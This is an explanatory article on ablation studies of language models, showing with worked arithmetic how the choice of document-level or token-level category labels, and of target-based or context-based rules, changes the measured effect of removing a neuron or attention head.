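# Defining the data category in ablation studies of language models

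## What an ablation study measures on a kind of text

In an ablation study, researchers remove one part of a trained language model to find out what that part does. They run the damaged model on some text and measure how much worse it predicts that text. If its predictions get worse mostly on French, computer code, or repeated phrases, the natural conclusion is that the part helps the model with that kind of text. The method belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by examining their inner workings.

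An ablation study's conclusion about a kind of text is based on an average over a chosen set of words. Choosing a different set can double or halve the average, even when the model and the removed part are the same.

### Prediction and loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every position it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The token that does come next is the target token, and everything before it is the context. The per-token loss grades the prediction. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target token:

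Lᵢ = −ln pᵢ

Loss is measured in nats. A model that is certain of the right token has a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. Halving the probability always adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so an ablation that lowers the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the loss on that token by 0.69 nats. The single loss figure that developers quote for a model is the mean of these per-token losses over a very large number of tokens.

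### Removing a component

The models in these studies are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. Each layer adds to that vector in turn. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then blocks of neurons, called multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, work on each position separately. At the end, the model turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A component is any part of the model that researchers can remove on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction in the vector.

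Researchers remove a component by overwriting its output, because the later layers still need some input in its place. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual replacements. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some reference text. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another piece of text, and researchers average the effects over many such replacements.

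These choices give different answers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that an activation of zero has no special meaning. If a neuron's activation is near 3 on almost all text, zero is an extreme value for it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains that overwriting a component deletes the information it carried and may also insert misleading information, so that later layers process the text as if it were some other text or receive activations unlike any in training. To isolate the effect of the deletion, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm. On a task in which the small model GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the right person's name, this constant caused, for the median component, only 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 33.0% of that of mean ablation and 17.7%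 of that of resampling. They measured how far the predictions moved from those of the intact model, not from the true next word, but the results still show that most of the effect the standard methods measured on this task came from something other than missing information.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared the methods by their effect on ordinary prediction loss. They ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. The loss rose from 1.89 nats to 2.43 with mean ablation, 2.49 with zero ablation, and between 4.5 and 5.9 with resampling. They took the resampled values from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, which disrupts the model more than taking them from ordinary prose, so the gap reflects the source of the replacements as much as the method.

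The choice of reference text also matters because mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across that text and preserve whatever is constant in it, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. Suppose a neuron's activation is close to 3 on every French token and close to 0 on everything else. A researcher who uses the neuron's mean over French text will replace values near 3 with about 3, see no effect on French, and call the neuron unimportant. Using its mean over English text would remove the whole signal.

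### From one token to a category

The ablation effect on token i is the loss with the component ablated minus the loss of the intact model:

Δᵢ = Lᵢ(ablated) − Lᵢ(intact)

For a data category C, meaning a set of tokens, the average effect is the sum of the effects divided by the number of tokens in C:

Δ(C) = (1/|C|) × Σ Δᵢ, with the sum running over every token i in C

The calculation below, for the sentence "Il habite à Paris." ("He lives in Paris."), uses invented probabilities and counts each word as one token. It omits the first word because nothing comes before it.

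| Target token | Probability, intact → ablated | Loss, intact | Loss, ablated | Rise in loss | Percentage rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| habite | 0.02 → 0.01 | 3.91 | 4.61 | +0.69 | +18% |
| à | 0.50 → 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.39 | +0.69 | +100% |
| Paris | 0.10 → 0.12 | 2.30 | 2.12 | −0.18 | −8% |
| . | 0.90 → 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.22 | +0.12 | +112% |

The four rises add up to 1.32 nats, so the average effect is 0.33. But "Paris" and the full stop belong to English as much as to French. If the category includes only "habite" and "à", the average is 0.69, about twice as large.

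The ablation effect in the formula is always the rise in a token's loss, in nats. It is easily confused with the token's loss in the intact model and with the percentage rise. The loss in the intact model shows how hard the token was to predict before the ablation. "Habite" was by far the hardest of the four, yet the ablation raised the loss on "à" by exactly as much. The percentage rise is largest for the full stop, where the loss went up by only 0.12 nats, because its starting loss was close to zero. Averaging the percentages is also misleading, since their mean is 55%, while the average loss over the four tokens rises by 19%, from 1.75 to 2.08.

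The rise in loss also depends on the target token's original probability. Suppose that removing a component lowers the token's score by one unit and leaves all other scores alone. If the token's probability was 0.1, it drops to 0.039 and the loss rises by 0.93 nats. If the probability was 0.99, it drops to 0.973 and the loss rises by only 0.02 nats. Heimersheim and Nanda call this flattening near certainty saturation, and list it among the main flaws of log-probability as a measure. A category full of easily predicted tokens can therefore show a small average effect even if the component contributes as much to the scores there as it does elsewhere.

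Effects can also be negative, as for "Paris" in the table. Researchers have found attention heads whose disruption regularly improves predictions, and in a plain average these improvements cancel part of the damage. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, instead averaged the absolute size of each change, which measures how much the component alters the loss in either direction. For the four tokens above, this average would be 0.42 rather than 0.33.

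### Total effect and direct effect

When researchers ablate a component and let the rest of the model run, the change spreads through every later layer before it reaches the prediction, so the ablation effect defined above is a total effect. The direct effect is what the component adds to the target token's score without passing through later components. Researchers measure it by overwriting the component while holding every other unit at its value in the intact run.

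A component's total effect can be much smaller than its direct effect. McGrath and colleagues ablated layers of a seven-billion-parameter model, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts and tracked the score of the token the model had ranked highest before ablation. After they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the top token's score lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score. So a small total effect is weak evidence that a component was doing little in the intact model.

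An ablation's total effect can also be much larger than its direct effect. Stolfo and colleagues studied "entropy neurons" in the final layer of several models. These neurons write in directions that barely affect the scores, but they lengthen the vector from which the model computes the scores. The model rescales that vector first, so a longer vector shrinks all the scores together and makes the model less confident. The researchers mean-ablated six such neurons in GPT-2 and measured the change in loss with the rescaling allowed to vary (the total effect) and with it held fixed (the direct effect). For some of the neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly.

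### An early example, head by head

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports this kind of measurement for more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. It focuses on induction heads, which continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

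They drew 10,000 random examples of 512 tokens each from their dataset and used the same examples for every model. They recorded the intact model's loss on each token. Then they set the output of one attention head to zero, ran the model again, and subtracted the old losses from the new. They repeated this for each head, at many points in the training of their small models.

The researchers zeroed a head in two ways. In a full ablation, everything after the missing head recomputes, including the attention patterns of later heads, which determine the earlier positions those heads draw on. A pattern-preserving ablation takes two runs. The first run leaves the model intact and saves all the attention patterns. In the second run, the researchers zero the head and force every later head to use its saved pattern. This removes the ablated head's effect on what later heads carry forward but keeps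 its effect on their attention patterns.

Olsson and colleagues based their main results on the pattern-preserving version. In an attention-only model, freezing the patterns makes the arithmetic almost linear, and the ablation amounts to subtracting from the scores every term that involves the head. However, an induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the token before it, and those marks influence where the induction head attends. A pattern-preserving ablation of the earlier head leaves that influence in place and so understates the earlier head's importance.

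Olsson and colleagues categorized tokens by position. They measured in-context learning, the improvement in prediction as the context grows, as the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th. After an early stage of training, this gap was roughly 0.4 nats. A head's contribution to the gap is its average ablation effect at position 500 minus its average ablation effect at position 50. Using this measure, they concluded that almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models comes from induction heads. Ablating most of the other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. This can happen even when an ablation makes the model worse at both positions, because the gap widens if the loss rises more at the 50th token than at the 500th.

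They ran no ablations on their large models, and they treated the evidence from small models with MLP blocks as only suggestive. Later work supports that caution. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads of each model removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain from repeated text, with the smallest reductions in the two larger GPT-2 models. Researchers still use the procedure. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) replaced induction heads with their mean output in models of up to three billion parameters and again measured the rise in loss on late tokens.

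### Which tokens are French?

The 500th token in a text is easy to identify, but which tokens are French depends on a definition. Researchers have claimed that a single neuron in a small model matters for French, and an ablation study can measure how much it matters only after someone chooses that definition. The category could include every token in a French document, even names, numerals and punctuation. It could also be limited to French words, perhaps including those that appear in an English restaurant review.

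The claim also implies a comparison, since a component whose removal damages all text equally does not matter for French in particular. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks, in five models. When they used one of their two methods to identify these components, ablating a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's set did. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.

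*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, names the replacement value, the metric and the reference text or images as choices that researchers often leave implicit. A claim about a kind of text requires three more decisions. Researchers have to decide which tokens belong to the category: those in whole documents, single words, or whatever a written rule picks out. They have to decide how to summarise the effects, because a plain average can come mostly from a few tokens. They also have to decide whether the effects themselves may influence which tokens belong. For example, researchers might rank a million tokens by ablation effect, keep the top thousand, notice that many of these are French, and report the average effect over the thousand. That average would be large whether or not the component had anything to do with French,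 because they picked the tokens for their large effects.

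## Labelling whole documents and labelling single tokens

Researchers who want to know which tokens are French can answer the question once for each document or once for each token.

### Where labels come from

A document label is a single category for a whole document, and every token in the document inherits it. If a file is labelled French, its commas, numerals and any English book titles count as French too. A token label is a category for an individual token, so it can change from one token to the next. A document label is a function g(d) of the document d, while a token label is a function h(d, i) of the document and the token's position i. In an ablation study, the label belongs to the target token, because the ablation effect is a change in the loss on that token.

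In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) labelled both whole documents and single tokens. They labelled documents by human language or programming language. The human-language labels came from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings that records the language of each text. For programming languages, they ran a code-recognition program on files from GitHub and kept those it classified with more than 90% confidence. For token labels such as "contains a digit", they wrote regular expressions, which are patterns that a program matches against the text. For parts of speech, they used a treebank, a corpus in which annotators have marked the grammatical role of each word.

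A keyword list is a cruder version of a regular expression. It can label a whole document based on the words in it, or label the words themselves. More recent studies often use a language model to assign each document a category.

Labelling tokens requires small decisions that don't arise when labelling whole documents. Treebanks label words, but models process tokens, so Gurnee and colleagues had to map each word's label onto its tokens. When they labelled subscripts in mathematical formulas, they included the tokens inside the braces but not the token that opens the subscript.

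### Neurons for French and for code

Gurnee and colleagues used their document labels to look for context neurons, which are active on most tokens of one kind of text. They studied seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To study languages, they took about 28,000 sequences in nine languages, each up to 512 tokens long, and averaged each neuron's activation over each sequence. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's activations. Limiting each probe to a single neuron let them find the neuron whose average activation best separated French sequences from the others.

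An average over a sequence does not show where the neuron is active. A neuron that responds only to French nouns would also have a high average on French text, so the probe could not distinguish it from a neuron that is active throughout the text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also recorded activations on individual tokens, and found neurons that were active almost everywhere in one kind of text and almost nowhere else. One such neuron in the one-billion-parameter model was active on the keyword "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages share that keyword. They suggested that these neurons help the model interpret tokens that mean different things in different contexts.

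Zero ablation was used to test whether the neurons mattered for prediction. Ablating one French neuron raised the loss by an average of 8% per French sequence in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on other languages barely changed. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, so a single one is a much smaller part of it. Each percentage is also relative to the model's own loss, which is lower in the larger model, so the ratio between the two increases is probably even larger when measured in nats.

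The check on individual tokens showed that the French neuron was active throughout French text, but it did not measure losses on those tokens. The 8% is an average over whole sequences, so the damage could be spread over most of the tokens or concentrated on a few.

Gurnee and colleagues were careful about calling these neurons French neurons or code neurons. They wrote that proving a neuron responds only to French would require defining French and then searching billions of tokens for exceptions. They already knew of some exceptions. Many of the code neurons did not activate on comments in code files, which are notes that programmers write for human readers. The French neuron activated on French names, and on other tokens strongly associated with France, in text that was not French. Gurnee and colleagues thought that these exceptions supported the general interpretation, which seems right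 as a description of the neurons. But the exceptions also show that a neuron can be inactive on some tokens in documents with the matching label and active on some tokens in documents without it.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to clean the code category a little by leaving the first 50 tokens of each sequence out of the average, since files often begin with a licence. This did little for HTML and XML files, which can contain ordinary prose throughout, and the probes were least accurate on those two. The French category was all parliamentary speech, and they warned that a probe might have picked up a style or a topic rather than the language.

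### How other tokens dilute the average

Suppose that a French document contains n tokens, of which m are French by a token label. Let T be the set of French tokens, R the rest, and p = m/n the French share. The average effect over the document D then splits into two parts:

Δ(D) = (1/n) × (sum over T + sum over R)

The sum over T is m times the average effect on French tokens, and the sum over R is n − m times the average effect on the rest. Dividing by n gives the dilution formula:

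Δ(D) = p × Δ(T) + (1 − p) × Δ(R)

If 70% of a document's tokens are French, and an ablation raises the loss by 0.20 nats on those tokens and doesn't change it on the others, the average increase over the document is 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14 nats. A researcher who reports 0.14 nats as the effect on French understates it by 30%.

Dividing 0.14 by 0.7 recovers the right answer only if the effect on the other tokens is zero. The document average cannot show whether it is, because many combinations give the same result:

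| Effect on French tokens (70%) | Effect on other tokens (30%) | Document average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

In the last row the component matters more for the names, numerals and punctuation than for the French words.

Dilution also distorts comparisons between categories. Suppose ablating one component raises the loss by 0.20 nats on French words and ablating another raises it by 0.20 nats on program code, with no effect on anything else. If French files are 90% French and code files are 50% code, the average increases over whole documents are 0.18 and 0.10 nats. The French component looks almost twice as important only because French files contain less other text.

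The comparison documents can contain members of the category too. If a share q of their tokens is French, and the effects on French and other tokens are the same as before, their average is q × Δ(T) + (1 − q) × Δ(R). Subtracting this from the average for French documents leaves

(p − q) × (Δ(T) − Δ(R))

With p = 0.7, q = 0.05 and the effects of 0.20 and 0 from the first example, the difference between French and other documents is 0.13 nats, while the true difference between French and other tokens is 0.20 nats.

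### Medical text, one token at a time

The share p can be low even when the document labels are accurate. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained a classifier to find medical documents in a corpus of educational web pages, and it marked 18% of the corpus's documents as medical. By their token labels, only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. If only medical tokens are affected, the average effect over a document with p = 0.5 is half the effect on its medical tokens. Medical tokens were also common in the documents the classifier didn't mark. About 23% of all documents had no medical tokens, 37% were more than a tenth medical, and the remaining 40% or so had some, but a tenth or less.

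Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training corpus and trained new models from scratch, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, to see whether the models would lack medical knowledge but keep related knowledge such as biology. They used both document labels and token labels to decide what to remove, so their results show how much can depend on the choice between them. Because they removed data rather than model components, the results don't show what any neuron or attention head does.

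They first defined medicine, mostly by the topics in the medical exams they planned to test the models on. They counted virology, neurology, human physiology and the pharmaceutical industry as medical, but not epidemiology, psychiatry, pregnancy or health policy. Other researchers could reasonably define medicine differently and get a different p from the same documents.

Rathi and Radford labelled tokens using the activations of an existing model, Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites those activations as a combination of about 16,000 features, only a few of which are active at once. One language model described what each feature responds to, and another judged whether the description was medical. After they discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.

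The researchers labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were active on it at least four standard deviations above their average. They then labelled any token next to a medical one as medical if any of the 600 features was active on it at all, and repeated this step until no labels changed. The aim was to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" and not just the word "catheter". They chose the thresholds mostly by looking at the results.

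Running such a large model over an entire training corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. This classifier used the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. It had an F1 of 0.894 on test documents. F1 combines precision (the share of tokens marked medical that are medical) and recall (the share of medical tokens that the classifier finds). The document classifier did better at its own task, with an F1 of 0.941 against document labels from a language model, but even a perfect document classifier would have labelled the non-medical tokens in medical documents as medical.

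Rathi and Radford then cleaned the texts on which they would measure the models' losses, in three passes:

1. They chose texts by source: PubMed articles for medicine, bioRxiv articles for biology, and arXiv and PhilPapers articles for general text.
2. A language model removed non-medical documents from the medical set and medical documents from the others.
3. They used their token labels to remove unrelated tokens from the documents that were left.

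An ablation study could build its categories with the same procedure. The first two passes improve the document labels, but only the third deals with dilution inside a document.

They expressed the result as a compute slowdown, which is the ratio of a filtered model's training compute to the compute an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, removing medical tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. Removing medical documents gave a slowdown of about 30 times.

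Part of this gap may come from how Rathi and Radford measured it. The third cleaning pass used the same labelling method as the token filter, so the test concentrated on the kind of token that the filter had removed. They noted that loss can favour filtering by token, and they also gave the largest models multiple-choice questions. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered ones on two of the three medical tests, and equally well on other subjects. In another experiment, with 521-million-parameter models, they varied the share of tokens removed between 3% and 50%. At the same loss on medical text, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology, so the advantage of token labels does not come only from removing more text.

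Even so, the token labels marked text about medicine, which Rathi and Radford described as a proxy for text from which a model learns medicine. Similarly, in an ablation study, a token can be clearly French and still be easy to predict without any knowledge of French, for instance when it repeats a word from the line above.

### What wrong labels do

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, looked at label errors in a method that combines training with ablation. They reserved a few neurons and one attention head in each layer for a subject they wanted to be able to remove. Text with that subject's label changed only the reserved parts during training. They switched the reserved parts off for some of the other text, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Text with no confident label trained the whole model in the usual way. After training, they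 set the reserved parts to zero. This last step is an ablation, but of a component they had built to match their labels.

Shilov and colleagues ran one experiment in which the labels were correct by construction. A language model translated a large set of English children's stories into Spanish, and every translation counted as Spanish. In the example they print, even a girl's name, Joy, becomes Alegría. They then withheld the labels of some Spanish stories to imitate a classifier that misses them.

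When ordinary filtering removed the labelled Spanish stories from training, the small share that had been missed was enough for the model to learn a good deal of Spanish. Reserving parts of the model for Spanish made missed labels far less harmful. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the reserved parts were ablated, the model's loss on Spanish was what an ordinary model would reach after seeing only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Measurements of the training updates suggested that once the labelled stories had concentrated Spanish in the reserved parts, the unlabelled stories mostly changed those parts too.

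Shilov and colleagues also tested the opposite mistake, English stories with a Spanish label. For most combinations of the two errors, their method removed more Spanish than filtering did, unless every Spanish story was labelled as Spanish. Its loss on English was usually somewhat higher.

For a more realistic test, they trained a model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They labelled each article with whichever of 64 topics Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest, and the biology articles held 3.7% of all tokens. Articles labelled as medicine or the environment can also contain a lot of biology. At any given loss on other subjects, the reserved parts produced a higher loss on biology than filtering did, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

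Shilov and colleagues checked whether a few tokens accounted for the higher loss on biology. They plotted the losses on individual tokens after the ablation and saw a broad shift towards higher values rather than a small group of extreme ones. This is better evidence than an average alone. But every token got its article's label, so the plot mixes biology terms such as "mitochondria" with common words such as "the" and "of". The plot also compares the overall distributions of loss in different models, so it does not show how much the loss rose on any particular token.

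Label errors matter differently in an ordinary ablation study, where the model has finished training and cannot learn from mislabelled text. A wrong label only causes a token's effect to be wrongly included in an average or left out of it. If a token classifier marks some tokens as French by mistake, the dilution formula still holds, with the classifier's precision in place of p. At a precision of 0.9, an effect of 0.20 on French tokens and 0 on the others is measured as 0.18.

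Missed tokens leave the average about the same if they resemble the ones that the classifier finds, but they bias it if they are mostly of a particular kind. For example, a classifier might miss words that French shares with English, such as "table" and "nation". The average would then cover only distinctively French words, on which ablating a French neuron may well have a larger effect.

Precision also depends on how common the category is. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of French tokens and wrongly marks 10% of the others as French. In text that is half French, its precision is 0.9. In text that is 5% French, it correctly marks 4.5% of all tokens and wrongly marks 9.5%, so its precision falls to 0.32. An effect of 0.20 nats on French tokens would appear as 0.064. Token labels can therefore be much purer than document labels in French files but mostly wrong in English ones.

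Gurnee and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. When they used the neuron as a classifier, its F1 was above 0.95. But titles are rare, and they accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations. The rest were on section headings, which made up such a small share of the non-title tokens that they barely affected the score.

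Researchers who have only document labels can still train a token classifier. Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its document or sentence, trained classifiers on these labels, and tested them against the labels from the sparse autoencoder. The classifiers did only slightly worse than one trained on the token-level labels. This is probably because ordinary words appear in both medical and non-medical documents, so a classifier that scores single tokens learns that these words are weak evidence of medicine.

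### A word's language can depend on its sentence

A French noun in a Spanish sentence gets the document's label, Spanish, although a dictionary lists it as French. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) examined how models represent such words. They first found features that were much more active in one language than in nine others, using translations of the same sentences to keep the content constant. Then they had a language model write short sentences that ended in a noun, and replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language.

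When the text began in Spanish, the Spanish feature was more active on French and Korean nouns than when the nouns stood alone, though less active than on Spanish nouns. The French feature became less active on the French nouns, and the Korean feature became less active on the Korean nouns. Both changes were larger for French, which is closer to Spanish. The model's representation of a word's language therefore depends partly on context and varies by degree. A yes-or-no token label can't record these degrees, and a label taken from a dictionary doesn't reflect context at all.

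Deng and colleagues also ablated the two features most specific to each language. Ablating a language's features raised the loss much more on texts in that language than on texts in other languages. But in some layers, ablating the French features also noticeably raised the loss on Spanish, because one of them was also among the top two for Spanish. The same features would have looked purely French if they had been compared only on French and Japanese texts.

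A language label can also stand in for a writing system. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, identified neurons active mainly in one language, then repeated the search with the text converted to the Latin alphabet. Hindi in its own script and Hindi in Latin letters activated largely separate sets of these neurons, and the romanized set had almost no overlap with the English one. Shuffling the words of each sentence changed these sets much less. A neuron that researchers find with ordinary Hindi documents may therefore respond to the script, which the label "Hindi" would not reveal.

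Both studies report the damage from ablation as an average for each language, not by token. Verma and colleagues used perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so the natural logarithm of a ratio of perplexities is an average ablation effect. In a one-billion-parameter model, they zeroed the Hindi neurons found in both normal and shuffled text. Perplexity on Hindi rose to 2.79 times its original value, an increase in loss of about 1.03 nats per token. Zeroing the same number of random neurons raised it to 1.06 times, or 0.06 nats. The Hindi neurons therefore matter for Hindi text, but these averages don't show whether they matter for its verbs, names or punctuation.

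Averages of this kind can also mislead about the direction of an effect. When Verma and colleagues replaced the activations of neurons specific to Hindi script with their averages on English, the model's generated text switched to fluent English. Perplexity fell to 0.31 times its original value, which on its own looks like a large improvement.

The French neuron that responds to French names raises the question of whether a neuron responds to a language or to the associated culture. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used Wikipedia articles in six languages to find language neurons, and a collection of proverbs, survey answers, stories and other material from six cultures to find culture neurons. On average, 56.7% of the neurons specific to a culture were not specific to its language. Some of this separation could come from genre,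 because the labels apply to whole collections and Wikipedia articles differ in genre from material such as proverbs.

### Crossing the two labels

Document labels are still useful alongside token labels, because some claims are about all the text in a language, not only its words. For example, French typography puts a space before a question mark, so a model that no longer identifies a text as French may predict its punctuation less accurately. A category limited to French words would exclude this effect.

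Researchers who have both labels can report four averages instead of one:

| | French token | Other token |
|---|---|---|
| **French document** | "habite" in a French report | A numeral or an English title in the same report |
| **Other document** | A French name in an English news story | An ordinary word in that story |

If a component helps with French words wherever they occur, ablating it should raise the loss on French tokens in both French and non-French documents. If it helps the model keep track of the surrounding language, ablating it should raise the loss on both French and other tokens in French documents, but only a little on French names in English documents. A single average over French documents cannot separate these possibilities. French tokens in non-French documents are the hardest group to measure, because they are rare and a classifier's mistakes can outnumber them. For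 this group, it is worth reading a sample of the labelled tokens by hand.

The exceptions that Gurnee and colleagues found belong to the same two mixed groups. Comments are non-code tokens in code documents, and French names in English text are French tokens in non-French documents. But the researchers observed where the neurons are active, which is not always where the loss changes. A neuron that activates on a French name can affect only later predictions, so ablating it there may raise the loss on the next word without changing the loss on the name.

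## Rules that look at the next token and rules that look only at the context

A token label such as "French" or "medical" describes the target token. Researchers also define categories by how the target token relates to the text before it. The best-known example is induction, which means predicting token B after token A because B followed A earlier in the text. Induction heads make this prediction.

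To measure how much an induction head matters, researchers need a category of tokens to which induction applies. When a token A that was earlier followed by B appears again, they can count the recurrence only if B follows again, or count it whatever comes next. Suppose that a text mentions Dr. Seuss and later contains "Dr." again. The narrower category includes this recurrence only if "Seuss" follows, while the wider one also includes it if another name, such as "Watson", follows.

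The narrower category needs a target-based rule, r(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), which depends on both the context and the target token xᵢ. The wider category needs only a context-based rule, r(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), which a researcher could apply before seeing the target token.

On artificial text, the choice makes almost no difference. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses the standard test for induction heads, which feeds the model sequences of random tokens (16 sequences of 128 tokens), each repeated once. In the repeat, every token is followed by the same token as before, so there are no misses apart from those caused by chance repeats within the 128 tokens. Ordinary text has more misses because a word like "Dr." can be followed by many different words.

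### One head, two averages

Suppose that A recurs at 100 places in a text. B follows at 60 of them, and some other token follows at the remaining 40. An induction head saves 1.0 nat on each hit and costs 0.5 nats on each miss. Ablating it therefore raises the loss by 1.0 on the hits and lowers it by 0.5 on the misses. The average ablation effects are:

- Hits only: (60 × 1.0) / 60 = 1.0 nat
- All recurrences: (60 × 1.0 − 40 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.4 nats

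The hits-only average measures how much the head helps when copying gives the right token, while the average over all recurrences measures its net benefit wherever it has something to copy. Reporting 1.0 nat as the head's value on repeated patterns overstates that net benefit by a factor of 2.5.

A head that raises the probability of B increases the loss on misses because probabilities add up to 1. If the head raises the probability of B from 0.19 to 0.51, the loss falls by ln(0.51/0.19), or 0.99 nats, when B follows. But the combined probability of all other tokens falls from 0.81 to 0.49. If they all shrink in proportion, the loss rises by ln(0.81/0.49), or 0.50 nats, when one of them follows. Any component that pushes the model towards copying will therefore lower the loss on hits, even if it pushes just as hard when copying is likely to be wrong.

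For the same reason, the hits-only average does not change with the share of recurrences that are hits:

| Share of recurrences that are hits | Average effect, hits only | Average effect, all recurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 33% | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 1.0 | −0.20 |

In the last row, the model would predict this text better without the head.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, call this share reliability. They trained small two-layer models on text in which they controlled how often pairs of tokens repeated and how reliable the repetitions were. Both properties strongly affected whether induction heads formed, and frequent, reliable repetition was sufficient for them to form. This makes sense because training lowers the loss on hits and misses alike, so a head that raises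 the loss on misses more than it lowers it on hits doesn't help the model overall.

Neither average alone shows how selective a head is. One head might lower the loss by 1.0 nat on hits and leave it unchanged on misses, because it copies only where other clues favour B. With 60% hits, it would lower the loss by an average of 0.6 nats over all recurrences. A head that lowered the loss by 0.8 nats on hits and raised it by 0.3 on misses would have an average of 0.36, close to the 0.4 of the indiscriminate head in the first example. Reporting hits and misses separately distinguishes all three heads.

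### A rule that uses the next token

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, used a target-based rule to examine which tokens one language model architecture predicts worse than another. Standard models use attention, which requires a lot of computation on long texts. Gated convolutions need less computation. They combine earlier positions using filters that the model learns in training and that do not adapt to the text being read. Arora and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and found that the gated convolutions predicted text slightly worse overall.

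They suspected associative recall, meaning the ability to retrieve something mentioned earlier in the text. Ordinary text doesn't come with labels that show which predictions require recall, so they used a rule. A token counts as a recall token if it meets two conditions:

1. It is the last token of a bigram (a pair of consecutive tokens) that appeared earlier in the same context.
2. That bigram occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data.

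The second condition removes bigrams such as "of the", which a model can learn in training and predict without looking back. Under this rule, the second "Seuss" in a text that mentions Dr. Seuss twice is a recall token if "Dr. Seuss" was rare in training. The rule is target-based because the bigram hasn't repeated until its last token appears.

The misses, such as "Watson" after a second "Dr.", go into the category of other tokens. If a model copied too often, the resulting errors would be spread across the 93.6% of tokens outside the recall category and would be hard to notice. The rule also finds only exact repetitions. Arora and colleagues give the example of a writer who could not afford an iPhone, bought an Android phone, and then remarked that it was much "cheaper". Predicting "cheaper" requires recalling the earlier sentence, but no bigram repeats.

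Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text. On average, they accounted for 82% of the gap between gated convolutions and attention.

### A slice's share of the gap

Arora and colleagues calculated this percentage by comparing average losses. Let p be the share of tokens in the category, G(C) the average loss of the weaker model minus that of the attention model on the category, and G the same difference over all tokens. The category's share of the gap is

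share = p × G(C) / G

with a maximum of 100%. The numerator is the category's part of the overall gap, weighted by p as in the dilution formula. The share is therefore the fraction of the gap that would close if the weaker model matched attention on the category and changed nowhere else.

For example, the gated convolution model H3, at about 360 million parameters, had a loss of 1.57 nats on recall tokens, while the attention model had 0.69. The gap was 0.88 nats on these tokens but only 0.095 nats overall. The reported losses imply that recall tokens made up about 7% of all tokens, slightly more than the stated 6.4%. They therefore account for 0.88 × 0.07 / 0.095, or about 65%, of the overall gap, in line with the 65.8% that Arora and colleagues report.

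The 100% cap applies when the weaker model does better than attention on the other tokens. The overall gap is then smaller than the contribution from recall tokens, so the uncapped formula gives more than 100%. This happened with RWKV, another architecture in the comparison, at the same size.

The shares varied a great deal across architectures and sizes:

| Architecture | About 70M parameters | 130M–170M | About 360M |
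|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution without gating | 44.4% | 40.1% | 40.5% |
| H3 | 63.2% | 88.4% | 65.8% |
| Hyena | 60.8% | 100% | 98.2% |
| RWKV | 57.9% | 100% | 100% |

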